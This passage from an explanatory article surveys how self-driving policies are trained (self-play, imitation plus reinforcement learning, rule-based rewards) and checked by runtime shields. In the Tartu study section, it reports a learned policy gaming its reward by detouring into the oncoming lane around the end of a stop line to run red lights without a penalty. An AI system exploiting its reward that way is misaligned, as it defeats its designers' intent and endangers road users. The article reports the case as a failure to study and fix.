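points, much less than a red-light penalty of 1. But a 2-minute wait is 400 steps and would cost about 1.3 points, so the best policy would run the light and pay. With short red lights, a car with a high penalty never had a reason to learn this. The policy reacts to the current situation and has no count of how long it has waited, and the researchers found that it also stopped at the much longer red lights it sometimes met in tests.

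In the best-known result, the policy drove more than 3 million km in simulation, or 17.5 years, between incidents. Only collisions and leaving the road count as incidents, so the figure doesn't measure compliance with red lights or right-of-way rules. The test conditions were also favourable. All 50 cars in each world ran the same policy with cautious settings, the traffic lights followed their normal cycle, and the researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion used in training. For comparison, they note that US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but those drivers share real roads with people who drive differently from them.

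The figure of 3 million km clearly depends on who else is on the road. In Waymax, a benchmark with recorded scenes from Waymo cars and simple programmed drivers, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed all of them and considered five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so these five happened within about 4,400 km, or at least one per 900 km. Short scenes with noisy data differ from ordinary driving, so the true gap between 900 km and 3 million km is probably smaller than these numbers suggest.

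The policy still beat the previous best results on Waymax and two other benchmarks, CARLA and nuPlan, without training on any of them. Only some of these results are evidence that it follows traffic rules. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting a car, and the policy rarely ran one there. nuPlan's score doesn't count red-light violations and rewards progress, so running a light can improve it.

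Self-play remains an active field. *SHRED* (2026), which trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians with different rewards, names Gigaflow as its closest predecessor among methods that don't use demonstrations. *SPACeR* (2025) notes that self-play policies can develop habits unlike those of human drivers and so fail to coordinate with them. For this reason, some researchers add imitation to the reward.

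### The Tartu study

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) followed the Gigaflow approach, aiming to eventually drive a real car in Tartu, Estonia. They trained on a detailed map of the city with 436 km of lanes. In each episode, 32 vehicles shared a 200 by 200 metre area with parked cars and pedestrians who walked along fixed paths. The rewards resembled Gigaflow's and included a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light.

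Stop lines without a traffic light carried no penalty. The map didn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are far more common in Tartu, so the researchers treated all these lines as yield lines, where a car needs to stop only to let someone pass. They suspect that Gigaflow did the same but found its paper contradictory. The paper's main text lists a penalty for running stop signs, but the reward formula in its appendix covers only red lights.

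Sisask and colleagues trained two networks of about 600,000 weights each, around a tenth of Gigaflow's size. The one analysed in more detail, a Transformer, trained on 57 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. It scored between 17 and 29 out of 100 on the three CARLA benchmarks, compared with Gigaflow's 92 to 99. Its collision record with vehicles and pedestrians was broadly similar to Gigaflow's, and much of the gap in scores came from broken traffic rules and wrong turns.

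#### Red lights

The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations and estimate that in about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed from green through yellow to red. Training penalized a car only if it touched the line while the light was red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the intersection when the light turns red. The researchers think this mismatch explains these cases, but they didn't test it by retraining with CARLA's definition. In many countries, a driver who crosses the line on green may legally finish clearing the intersection on red, so many of these violations may not be illegal.

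The other 16% were reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that meets its wording but defeats its purpose. Each stop line in the simulator spans only the lane that enters the intersection. The car moved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through the red light without a penalty, which earned it more reward than waiting. Raising the red-light penalty would have made this detour more attractive, because the manoeuvre never triggered the penalty. A limit on the number of violations would also have failed, because the simulator counted none. The researchers suggest an additional penalty for driving through an intersection while its light is red.

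It is unclear why Gigaflow avoided both problems. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, it modelled lights and penalties in nearly the same way, yet on one of the benchmarks their Transformer ran red lights about 70 times as often as Gigaflow. If the 84% share also holds for that benchmark, excluding those violations would still leave a ratio of about 11. Gigaflow trained for longer, with a larger network and on versions of CARLA's own maps. Sisask and colleagues can't separate the effects of these differences, though larger networks made little difference in their preliminary runs.

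#### Stop lines and pedestrians

On CARLA, the policy often drove past stop signs. The researchers watched 117 cases. In 62%, there was nobody to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. As one would expect from its rewards, the policy had learned to avoid crashes at intersections but not to stop at signs.

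To test whether the policy used stop lines, the researchers built 63 scenarios on the Tartu map in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions. The car on the side road, which was legally required to yield, did so in 41% of scenarios, close to the 50% expected by chance. The car on the main road yielded in the other 59%. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy and repeated the test, the result changed in only one scenario, where the car on the side road now yielded.

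ChauffeurNet, by contrast, reacted to stop signs because they helped it copy its recorded drivers. In self-play, all cars share one policy and can settle on any convention that prevents collisions. If none of them uses the line to decide who goes first, the line carries no information about what the others will do, and no reward depends on it. Such a convention works as long as every driver follows it, but human drivers in Tartu follow the signs.

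In 64 scenarios, the policy stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already crossing, it yielded in 85% of cases, stopping before the crosswalk in 14% and passing behind the pedestrian in 71%. In the remaining 15%, it drove across in front. If the local rule required a full stop, the compliance rate would be 14%. The policy received no reward for letting pedestrians cross and no penalty for driving past one waiting at the kerb, whereas it risked a collision with one already walking.

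The policy did learn some lawful behaviour without a specific reward for it. In 127 of the 128 scenarios where the car started in the wrong lane for its next turn, it changed to the correct lane before turning. Turning across another lane risks a collision, which may be why the policy learned this rule and not the one about stop lines.

Sisask and colleagues propose longer training and larger networks, as well as explicit rewards or human data for rules that policies don't learn on their own. They say they have not yet found a general way to compute whether a car has yielded at a stop line. The right-of-way formula by Maierhofer and colleagues is a candidate. If it were used, its thresholds would become part of the reward, and training would reinforce any behaviour that satisfied them, including unintended behaviour.

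The random penalties in this study also show how the size of a penalty affects behaviour. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road did so more often, but raising the penalty beyond a quarter of the maximum made no difference. The researchers suggest that leaving the road brings so little benefit that a small penalty is enough to deter it. Cars with a collision penalty below a tenth of the maximum were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles, although only about 19% of random pairs would include such a car. The other car's penalty mattered little, so even a very cautious driver can't prevent every crash that a careless one causes.

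### Why rare events are hard to learn

The red-light penalty in Gigaflow could be as small as 1 because red lights are common and the gain from running one is small. A rare accident needs a much larger penalty. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua argued that needing such a large penalty for a rare event makes learning from rewards alone impractical.

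Suppose an episode ends in an accident with probability $p$ and then has a return of $-r$. All other episodes have returns between −1 and 1, depending for example on whether the car overtook. Accidents lower the average return by $pr$. If $pr$ is much smaller than 1, a policy that overtakes recklessly can have a higher average return than a careful one, so the penalty $r$ has to be at least around $1/p$.

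But a large, rare penalty makes the return very noisy. The average squared return is at least $pr^2$, and the average return can't be further from zero than $pr + (1-p)$. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so

$$\text{Var}[R] \ \ge\ pr^2 - \big(pr + (1-p)\big)^2$$

With $r = 1/p$, the first term is $1/p$ and the second is less than 4. The variance therefore grows like $1/p$.

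Take $p$ as one in a million and $r$ as one million. The accident then lowers the average return by 1 point, as intended. The variance is about one million and the standard deviation about 1,000 points, while ordinary episodes differ by at most 2. To estimate the average return to within 0.1 points (one standard error), the program needs

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{0.1^2} = 100 \text{ million}$$

episodes, which would contain about 100 accidents. Without accidents, 100 episodes would be enough. For the accident probability of one in a billion that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues have in mind, the number rises to 100 billion.

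If training uses batches of 10,000 episodes, 99% of batches contain no accident, so their updates favour whatever raises the ordinary return, including reckless overtaking. The other 1% contain an accident, which shifts the batch's average return by 100 points and outweighs everything else in it. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected return, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. Constrained reinforcement learning has a similar problem. It replaces the huge penalty with a count of accidents, but that count is zero in 99% of batches, which leaves almost no data for adjusting the multiplier.

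Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that safety requirements belong outside the learned part. In their design, a network learns what the car should aim for, such as its target speed and which vehicles to let pass. A conventional planner then finds a path that serves these aims and satisfies fixed safety constraints.

The argument applies to rules that matter only in unusual situations, such as when a police officer overrules a green light, but many rule violations are not rare. A policy that ignores stop signs will do so at every stop sign, so a moderate penalty gives plenty of feedback. The Tartu policy drove around red lights because of how its penalty was defined, and more training episodes would not have corrected that.

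#### Simulating dangerous scenes more often

A developer can make dangerous scenes more common in a simulator than they are on the road, then give each one less weight so that the average stays correct. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Suppose that all accidents in the example happen when a child runs out from between parked cars. This occurs in one of 100,000 episodes, and the car hits the child in a tenth of them, which gives the same one in a million. The developer now puts the child into half of all episodes. Each of these gets a weight of

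$$\frac{0.00001}{0.5} = 0.00002$$

and the others get a weight of about 2. The weighted penalty for an accident is then 20 points instead of a million. Accidents occur in 5% of the simulated episodes, so they still lower the average return by $0.05 \times 20 = 1$ point. But their contribution to the variance is now only about $0.05 \times 20^2 = 20$, down from a million. Some 2,000 episodes give the accuracy that previously took 100 million.

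This depends on knowing the dangerous scenes in advance. Imagine that a tenth of all accidents have some other cause that the developer hasn't thought of. These accidents happen in the other half of the episodes, where each one has a weight of 2 and so counts as a penalty of 2 million. They occur in one of 20 million simulated episodes and add

$$\frac{(2{,}000{,}000)^2}{20{,}000{,}000} = 200{,}000$$

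to the variance. Overlooking a tenth of the accidents thus leaves a fifth of the original variance. The developer also needs to know how often children really run into the road. If the estimate is ten times too low, so is the effective penalty.

The amount of driving in Gigaflow's training makes the original argument less of an obstacle. Even at the test rate of one incident per 3 million km, 1.6 billion km of training would contain about 530 incidents, and training was far more chaotic than the test. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also made danger more common by making up to 5% of road users unable to see other vehicles at times and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason. The paper describes no reweighting to correct for this, so the policy learned to drive in traffic more dangerous than real traffic, which probably makes it more cautious than the rewards alone would suggest.

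They also discarded about 80% of the simulated steps before each update. A second network predicts the return, and the program drops steps where the action turned out about as well as predicted, such as driving straight on an empty road, because they would hardly change the weights. This more than doubled the speed of training. In a comparison with less computing power, the version without the filter levelled off at a clearly lower score on one of the CARLA benchmarks. The filter concentrates learning on surprising events, but the simulator still has to produce them.

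## Imitation followed by reinforcement learning, and the case for relying on training

Reinforcement learning teaches a policy only the behavior that the reward encourages. The Tartu policy, for example, ignored stop lines without a traffic light because its reward included no penalty for crossing them. To make it drive like an ordinary motorist, developers would have to write a reward for every habit that other drivers rely on. Imitation learning picks up such habits from recordings without anyone listing them, but it also copies the drivers' faults and has few examples of unusual situations.

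Developers therefore often train a policy by imitation until it drives passably, then let it practise in simulation with rewards that target behaviour it learned poorly from the demonstrations. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives: alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning, or running them in parallel. A survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), concludes that reinforcement learning is most useful as an addition to imitation, for example to teach a policy to recover from its own errors.

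A human driver's correct behaviour can also be wrong for a car that sees less. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that learns from recordings made in clear weather, then drives in fog at the speed of someone who could see much further. More clear-weather recordings wouldn't help, because nobody in them slows down for fog. The paper restricted what a simulated car could see and compared pure imitation with imitation plus a small penalty for collisions and for leaving the road. With a view of only 4 metres, adding the penalty reduced the share of scenes in which the car left the road from 7.2% to 4.3%, while collisions stayed at about 24%. With an unrestricted view, collisions fell from 22.2% to 21.2%. These gains were modest, and the failure rate remained high.

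### The joint objective and its weight

The two methods can share one training objective:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[\log \pi(a \mid s)]$$

The first term is the average return from simulated driving, as in the previous section. The second is computed over the recorded drives $\mathcal{D}$ from the logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the driver's action $a$ in situation $s$. It is zero if the policy predicts every recorded action with certainty and falls without limit as the probability of a recorded action approaches zero. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much reward to give up to keep the policy close to the drivers' behavior.

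The rolling stop shows what the weight does. Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 recorded drivers stop fully at a stop sign, and that the reward pays one point for a full stop. If the policy stops fully with probability $p$, training maximises

$$p + \alpha\,\big(0.005 \log p + 0.995 \log (1-p)\big)$$

| Weight of imitation $\alpha$ | Full stops |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 99% |

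At low weights, the share of rolling stops that remains is roughly $\alpha$. Reducing it to one in a million would require a weight of about a millionth, and imitation would then also have almost no influence on the rest of the driving. A car that always takes the more probable action would stop every time once $\alpha$ falls below about 0.5. If the reward contains nothing about stop signs, the best value is $p = 0.5\%$ at every weight, so the policy copies the drivers.

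The imitation term applies only to situations in the recorded data. In other situations, the reward is the only training signal, although behavior learned from similar recorded situations will carry over to some extent.

### BC-SAC and the hardest one per cent

Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo (2022) tested this objective in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They trained a policy called BC-SAC on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. In practice they alternated the two terms, with one imitation update after every eight reward updates.

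The reward penalised the car for coming within 1 metre of another vehicle or the road edge, and the penalty grew the further the car went past that limit. The researchers left everything else to imitation, including red lights, signs, speed limits and right of way.

To find hard scenes, they trained a classifier on about 86,000 segments that people had labelled. It predicts whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove the segment again in simulation. The researchers used its scores to pick out the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of a separate set of 4 million segments. All the methods did best when they trained on the hardest 10%, which gave these results:

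| Training | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, full test set | Distance covered, compared with the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation on recorded situations | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation in closed loop | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Both (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

A failure is a collision or a departure from the road. On the hardest scenes, BC-SAC had 38% fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods and 40% fewer than reinforcement learning alone. On the full test set, closed-loop imitation did slightly better than BC-SAC, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. BC-SAC also covered less ground, which makes failures easier to avoid. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a large loss of safety.

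A car that ran a red light without hitting anything would count as a success in this table. Lu and colleagues also classified 40 failures of BC-SAC and 40 of closed-loop imitation. One BC-SAC failure and two imitation failures were collisions after the car ran a red light. Seven BC-SAC failures and no imitation failures were collisions after the car moved into the wrong lane or merged badly. They attribute a small number of BC-SAC's failures to the lack of any reward for following traffic rules. In another 15 BC-SAC failures, a vehicle following its recorded track hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been.

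*CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024), from the delivery-robot and self-driving company Nuro, separates the two methods. A network trained by imitation generates several paths, and a second network trained by reinforcement learning chooses among them. The second network estimates each path's progress and risk, discards paths above a risk limit, and picks one with good expected progress from the rest. If every path exceeds the limit, it tries to minimise risk instead. This resembles a runtime checker, except that the risk estimate is learned and can be wrong in the same unfamiliar scenes as the policy.

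In Waymax, collisions occurred in 16.8% of scenes, down from 41.3% with the imitation network alone, but departures from the road rose from 14.2% to 21.7%. Booher and colleagues write that Nuro also ran such policies on public roads, but they give no violation or collision rates for those drives.

### Closed-loop results since 2025

Self-play has since reduced the amount of human data the combination needs. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a small network by imitation on 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then froze this network, called the anchor, and trained a new policy from scratch for the equivalent of about 63 years of self-play. The reward was one point for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or leaving the road. A further penalty grew with the difference between the policy's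 action probabilities and the anchor's.

Unlike BC-SAC's imitation term, which applies to recorded situations, this penalty applies to the situations the policy encounters during self-play. Human habits can therefore influence the policy even in situations that were never recorded, but only as far as a network trained on 30 minutes of data can predict what a human would do.

The researchers tested the policies among recorded road users in 10,000 scenes of 9 seconds each. The anchored policies caused a collision in 0.6 to 0.7% of scenes, compared with 2.1% for the policy trained by self-play alone and 1.6% for an imitation-based policy trained on 52 days of driving. Collisions were also milder with an anchor. About 50 of the 213 collisions caused by the self-play policy changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, compared with about one of the 62 caused by an anchored policy. In videos, the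 anchored cars kept larger gaps, cut in less and yielded more at intersections.

The headline figures leave out departures from the road, which the anchor increased from 0.6% to 1.4% of scenes with 30 minutes of human data. As a result, the share of scenes completed without any collision or departure hardly changed, from 96.7% to 96.8%. With 3 hours of data it was 97.3%. Even a collision rate of 0.7% means a collision about every 20 minutes of simulated driving, and on the 200 hardest scenes the rate was 2.1 to 2.8%. Some of these collisions were unavoidable because the recorded cars can't react.

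Cornelisse and colleagues list the policy's inputs as its own state, nearby road users, and the edges, lanes and lines of the road, but not traffic lights. The more frequent yielding is encouraging, since the reward had no term for it, but a policy with these inputs can respond to a red light only by reacting to other road users.

Other recent work also concentrates on collisions and staying on the road. In *AXE* (2026), a policy first imitates recorded drives and then trains in a simulator that reconstructs real streets as images. An episode ends with a penalty if the car hits something, leaves the road or crosses a boundary. In *Lao Siji* (2026), training includes situations that the policy got into by itself. The recording does not match the car's position, the time or the traffic in these situations, so the method takes only the car's sideways position in the lane from the human driver.

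The scoring program in that study doesn't read traffic lights. Over three training runs, the final policy caused 44 front-end collisions. The human driver's timing was known for 35 of them, and in 31 of these the policy was ahead of the human, typically by 2 seconds. Eight of the 12 collisions at stops or when starting from a stop line were with crossing traffic. A human waiting at a stop line is often letting another vehicle pass, so a policy that leaves 2 seconds earlier may collide with it.

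A policy may be able to learn basic driving without imitating human recordings. *DriveZero* trains its first policy entirely by reinforcement learning, in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, and uses recordings only to set up scenes and destinations. It then transfers the behaviour to a policy that drives from camera images. As with Gigaflow, the developers have to write every rule they care about into the reward.

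### Highway Code rules in the reward

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, University of Surrey and George Washington University, 2026) puts traffic rules into the second stage of training. Its vision-language-action model receives a camera image, the car's speed and other measurements as text, and a navigation instruction. It returns throttle and steering commands with a written explanation. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate an automatic driver in the CARLA simulator from about 20,000 images. That driver followed a route and reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead.

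The second stage added three rules based on the UK Highway Code:

- Rule 125 covers safe speed. Road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility each give a speed threshold, and the lowest one applies.
- Rule 126 covers following distance. The program multiplies a basic stopping distance by the largest of several factors, for example for a slippery road or poor visibility.
- Rule H covers priority for pedestrians and cyclists. If the car has to yield, for instance to someone waiting to cross the road it is turning into, it must begin to slow down.

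A second vision-language model, which training doesn't change, looks at the image and reports facts such as "wet road" or "pedestrian crossing". A logic program works out which rules apply. For each image, the policy proposes four actions, a simple model of the car's motion predicts where each would lead, and the program checks the result against the rules. The reward for an action is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i + 0.05\,\frac{n_{\text{pass}}}{n} - \lVert a - a^* \rVert^2$$

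where $n$ is the number of rules that apply, $s_i$ is 1 for a rule the action satisfies and −1 for one it breaks, $n_{\text{pass}}$ counts the satisfied rules, and $a^*$ is the expert's action. Training makes the actions that score above the average of their group of four more likely.

Suppose a pedestrian is waiting, only Rule H applies, and the expert drives on with the throttle at 0.5. Copying the expert scores −1. Releasing the throttle, if that slows the car enough, scores $1.05 - 0.25 = 0.80$. Now suppose all three rules apply and both actions satisfy the other two. Copying the expert then scores 0.37, so the advantage of yielding shrinks from 1.80 to 0.43. If the expert's throttle had been at 0.9, yielding would score only 0.24, less than breaking the rule. Because the reward is an average over the rules that apply, each violation lowers the reward less when more rules apply. Adding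 the scores instead of averaging them would avoid this.

The overall pass rate rose from 92.9% after imitation to 97.6% with the best of three reinforcement learning variants. Dagda and colleagues also give a score from −1 to 1 for each rule, which converts to the following compliance rates:

| Rule | After imitation | Best variant |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 96% | 100% |
| Following distance | 87% | 90% |
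| Yielding | 0% | 100% |

The policy trained by imitation alone broke the yielding rule every time it applied, yet passed 92.9% of checks overall, because yielding accounted for at most about 7% of them. The other two variants passed roughly 90% of the yielding checks. None of the three mastered following distance, which changes constantly with what the car ahead does.

Speed compliance on roads labeled icy rose from 43.6% to 100%, but the increase may have had little to do with ice. The paper describes driving in clear and rainy weather, and the vision-language model may have labeled some wet roads as icy.

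#### Limits of the result

In this open-loop test, the policy received about 3,600 held-out images from recorded simulator drives and predicted its actions for the next five time steps. The test can't show whether or when the policy would set off again after slowing for a pedestrian.

The same rule checks provided both the training reward and the test score. If the vision-language model fails to detect a child at the kerb, the yielding rule doesn't apply, so the policy receives no penalty in training and the test records no violation. All three rules also favour slower driving, and neither the reward nor the test includes reaching the destination. The best variant braked more than the other two (38.7% against about 30% when driving straight) and accelerated less (4% against about 10%). It also came closer to the expert's throttle and steering than the others did, so it hadn't simply learned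 to stop everywhere. It remains unclear how much of its compliance is good judgement and how much is general caution.

The researchers also retrained the best variant with one rule at a time left out of the reward. These are the violation rates:

| Rules in the reward | Yielding | Safe speed | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without yielding | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
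| Without safe speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

Dagda and colleagues conclude that each rule mainly affects the behaviour it describes, but the yielding results don't fit this. Removing the speed rule worsened yielding almost as much as removing the yielding rule itself. A policy that never received a reward for yielding still broke the yielding rule only 6.1% of the time, compared with 100% after imitation, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than that reward.

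The other two rules may have taught the car to slow down in general. The imitation penalty is another possible explanation, because the policy was still a poor copy of the expert after the first stage. Its average throttle error was 47%, which the second stage reduced to 19%. A version trained in the second stage with only the imitation penalty would separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one. The paper also reports a 5.9% violation rate for following distance with all three rules, while its compliance score implies a rate of about 10%.

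The study is still good evidence that a rule-based reward can accompany a large change in behaviour that imitation failed to produce. It is weaker evidence that the rule itself caused the change, or that the car would comply when its own actions affected the scene.

### The case for relying on training

People who favour training over written rules usually argue that driving takes judgement that is hard to write down as rules. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said the company used to build its software from separate, explicit parts because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla then replaced the old code with an end-to-end network, which runs from the sensors to the controls.

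Teslarati reports Elluswamy's example of a car that can either drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. A written rule would have to specify how deep the puddle must be and how much clear road counts as empty. If the limit is 100 metres, the car may go around with 101 metres clear but not with 99, although the danger is practically the same. A network trained on many people's driving can adjust gradually to the depth of the water, the traffic and the view ahead. Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems" and argues that a network learns people's values from their driving.

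He also argues that a system can lose useful details when one part passes information to the next. A driver can often tell from an animal's movements whether it is about to cross the road. If a perception program reports only "animal, 12 metres ahead, on the verge", the planner cannot use those movements. In an end-to-end network, training can adjust every stage so that the useful details are passed on. A runtime checker that works from a short list of facts also lacks these details, whatever rules it contains.

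Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, makes a similar case. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, its co-founder Alex Kendall came to see rule-based driving systems as expensive and inflexible. When he started the company in 2017, most of its competitors were writing huge programs to cover every unusual case, according to Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Each new exception in such a program can interact with the existing ones, and engineers have to repeat part of the work in every new city. Wayve argues that its network adapts more easily. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) offers some support for this, since its method adapts a policy to another city through self-play on that city's map. However, the Tartu policy shows that practice on a local map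 doesn't teach a local rule that the reward leaves out.

A learned policy can also improve as data accumulates, without anyone writing new rules. According to anonymous notes on a 2025 talk by Elluswamy, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Tesla's fleet could supply 500 years of driving data per day. Most of it is boring, so the company uses triggers to collect the interesting parts. Cornelisse and colleagues tested how more data affected their imitation-based comparison policy. It caused a collision in 25% of scenes when trained on 10 minutes of driving, 3.3% with 30 hours, and 1.6% with 52 days. The trend supports the argument, but the last halving of the collision rate took about 40 times as much data.

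*Improving While Deployed* (2026) also provides some evidence on whether fixed objectives do worse than human examples. In difficult closed-loop scenes, a policy that imitated people taking over from the system had a success rate of 75.30%, compared with 75.13% for a method called rule refinement. The difference is negligible, although the paper concludes that predefined objectives struggle with varied interactions.

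The argument from human values is weakest where drivers habitually break the law, as nearly all do at stop signs by Elluswamy's own account. A policy that learns from these drivers will pick up the habit. The best reply is that training doesn't have to end with imitation. Developers can select lawful examples or put the rule in the reward, and the network can still weigh the rule against everything else in the scene. On this view, the yielding result from Surrey is an example of how training can correct a policy without an extra program in the car.

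None of these arguments amounts to a claim that driverless cars need no runtime checker. In a post reprinted in the blog essay *Introduction*, Elluswamy concedes that end-to-end driving is "by no means the consensus approach", and the notes on his talk list safety guarantees among the main challenges. Tesla launched a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. Elluswamy's description of a single network from sensors to controls doesn't settle whether another program can still override its commands. IoT Insider reports that Wayve's rides with Uber in London have a trained and licensed driver in the car to supervise the system, so they don't test the network on its own. Waymo does run cars without drivers, but its executive Thirumalai told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale it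 operates.

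## Checking the rules while the car is driving

A runtime checker tests only what the policy proposes, so developers can attach the same checker to a network trained by imitation or reinforcement learning, or to hand-written planning software.

### One cycle, step by step

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, built a checker that enforces Chinese traffic law on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. One of their examples starts with a proposal for the next 8 seconds, in which the car slows down on its way to a traffic light. The checker takes the planned positions and speeds and combines them with a prediction of what everything else on the road will do. Here another car changes lanes, a pedestrian stands still, and the light turns from green to red:

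| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned speed (m/s) | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Distance to stop line (m) | 44.0 | 30.7 | 19.2 | 8.2 | −0.8 |
| Predicted light | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | red |

The checker then evaluates each rule using these figures. The red-light rule applies when the light is red and the car is less than 2 metres from the stop line. Unless the car is turning right, its speed must then fall below 0.5 m/s within 3 seconds. At 8 seconds the car is past the line and still moving, so the plan fails.

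Instead of replacing the plan with a fallback, Sun and colleagues' checker alters it as little as possible. It looks for the earliest moment at which the robustness drops below a chosen threshold, which is 10 in this example. At 6 seconds the robustness is 6.15, the distance to the line minus the 2 metres in the rule. The program then calculates which planned quantity would raise this number most. The calculation resembles training with a rule-derived loss, except that the gradient changes the plan and leaves the network alone. The distance to the stop line has the largest gradient, 0.5, so the checker moves the planned position at 6 seconds back by

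$$\frac{10-6.15}{0.5} = 7.7 \text{ m}$$

The robustness at that moment rises to 13.85, above the target, because the smoothed minimum splits the gradient between the distance to the stop line and the distance to the edge of the junction. The line and the edge are in the same place, so moving the car changes both distances.

The planned position at 8 seconds is unchanged and still past the line, so one repair doesn't make this plan legal. It holds the car back for now, and the method depends on repeating the check on the next proposal a fraction of a second later. A final check covers commands that aren't part of the path. The example is set in fog, when the law requires fog lights and hazard lights. Apollo leaves both off, so the checker switches them on.

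### Correcting a choice or restricting it in advance

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes placing a shield either before or after the policy. A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe actions to choose from at every step. A shield placed after the policy lets it choose any action and replaces that action only if it is unsafe.

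A list of permitted commands works well for a policy like that of Zhang and colleagues, which has only three. Near an occupied intersection, the shield could remove "drive at 5 m/s" and leave "creep" and "brake". A policy that plans a path has infinitely many options, so the developer would have to describe a permitted region and build the network to stay within it. A runtime checker sits after the policy and needs only its output.

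In either place, the shield has to look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. They treat the problem as a game in which the environment chooses what happens, the car responds, and the car loses if it reaches a forbidden state. Before deployment, a program works out the states from which the car can avoid losing, whatever the environment does. The shield then permits only actions that keep the car within those states. The calculation requires a simplified model of the environment that includes everything the real one might do. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) explains that a program can store the results in a table beforehand or analyse the current situation at runtime. Traffic has far too many situations for a table, so checkers for cars usually do the analysis while the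 car is driving.

Papers also differ on when a shield should intervene. The shield in *Follow the STARs* (2025) intervenes only if a violation would surely follow, while the one in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* overrides any action it can't prove safe. If an oncoming car might turn across the lane, a collision is possible but not certain, so only the second shield would intervene. Only this stricter standard supports a guarantee, but it also makes the car brake for many things that never happen.

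### Why the car never runs out of safe options

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a parked lorry 22 metres ahead. It can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. The policy proposes to continue at the same speed for one second. That would leave 12 metres, which is enough to stop, so the checker accepts. After that second, the policy proposes the same action. This would leave only 2 metres, so the checker rejects the proposal and brakes, and the car stops 2 metres from the lorry.

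A checker that looked for collisions only within the proposed one second of driving would have accepted the second proposal too, because the car would not yet have reached the lorry. The car would then have hit the lorry at almost 9 m/s despite full braking. *gatekeeper* (2022) describes this weakness of planning over a limited horizon and addresses it with a backup controller that can bring the vehicle into a set of safe states and keep it there.

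The general argument is an induction. The car starts with a safe fallback, for example because it is parked. Whenever it has one, there are two possibilities:

- The checker accepts a proposal, which it does only if a safe fallback still exists afterwards.
- The checker rejects the proposal, and the car carries out the fallback it already has. The rest of a safe fallback is itself a safe fallback.

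Either way, the car still has one, so it always will. The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the policy. It would hold even if the policy's proposals were random, although the car would then brake most of the time.

Pek and Althoff turn this into a working method in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. Their checker calculates how long the car can follow a proposal and still have a way out, so it doesn't have to reject a long proposal because of a problem near its end. With the lorry, this is 1.2 seconds, after which exactly 10 metres remain. The checker accepts that first part and attaches a fallback to it. The car usually doesn't perform the fallback, because a new proposal with its own fallback arrives first. Each fallback ends in a state from which the car can remain free of collisions indefinitely, such as standing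 still in a suitable place.

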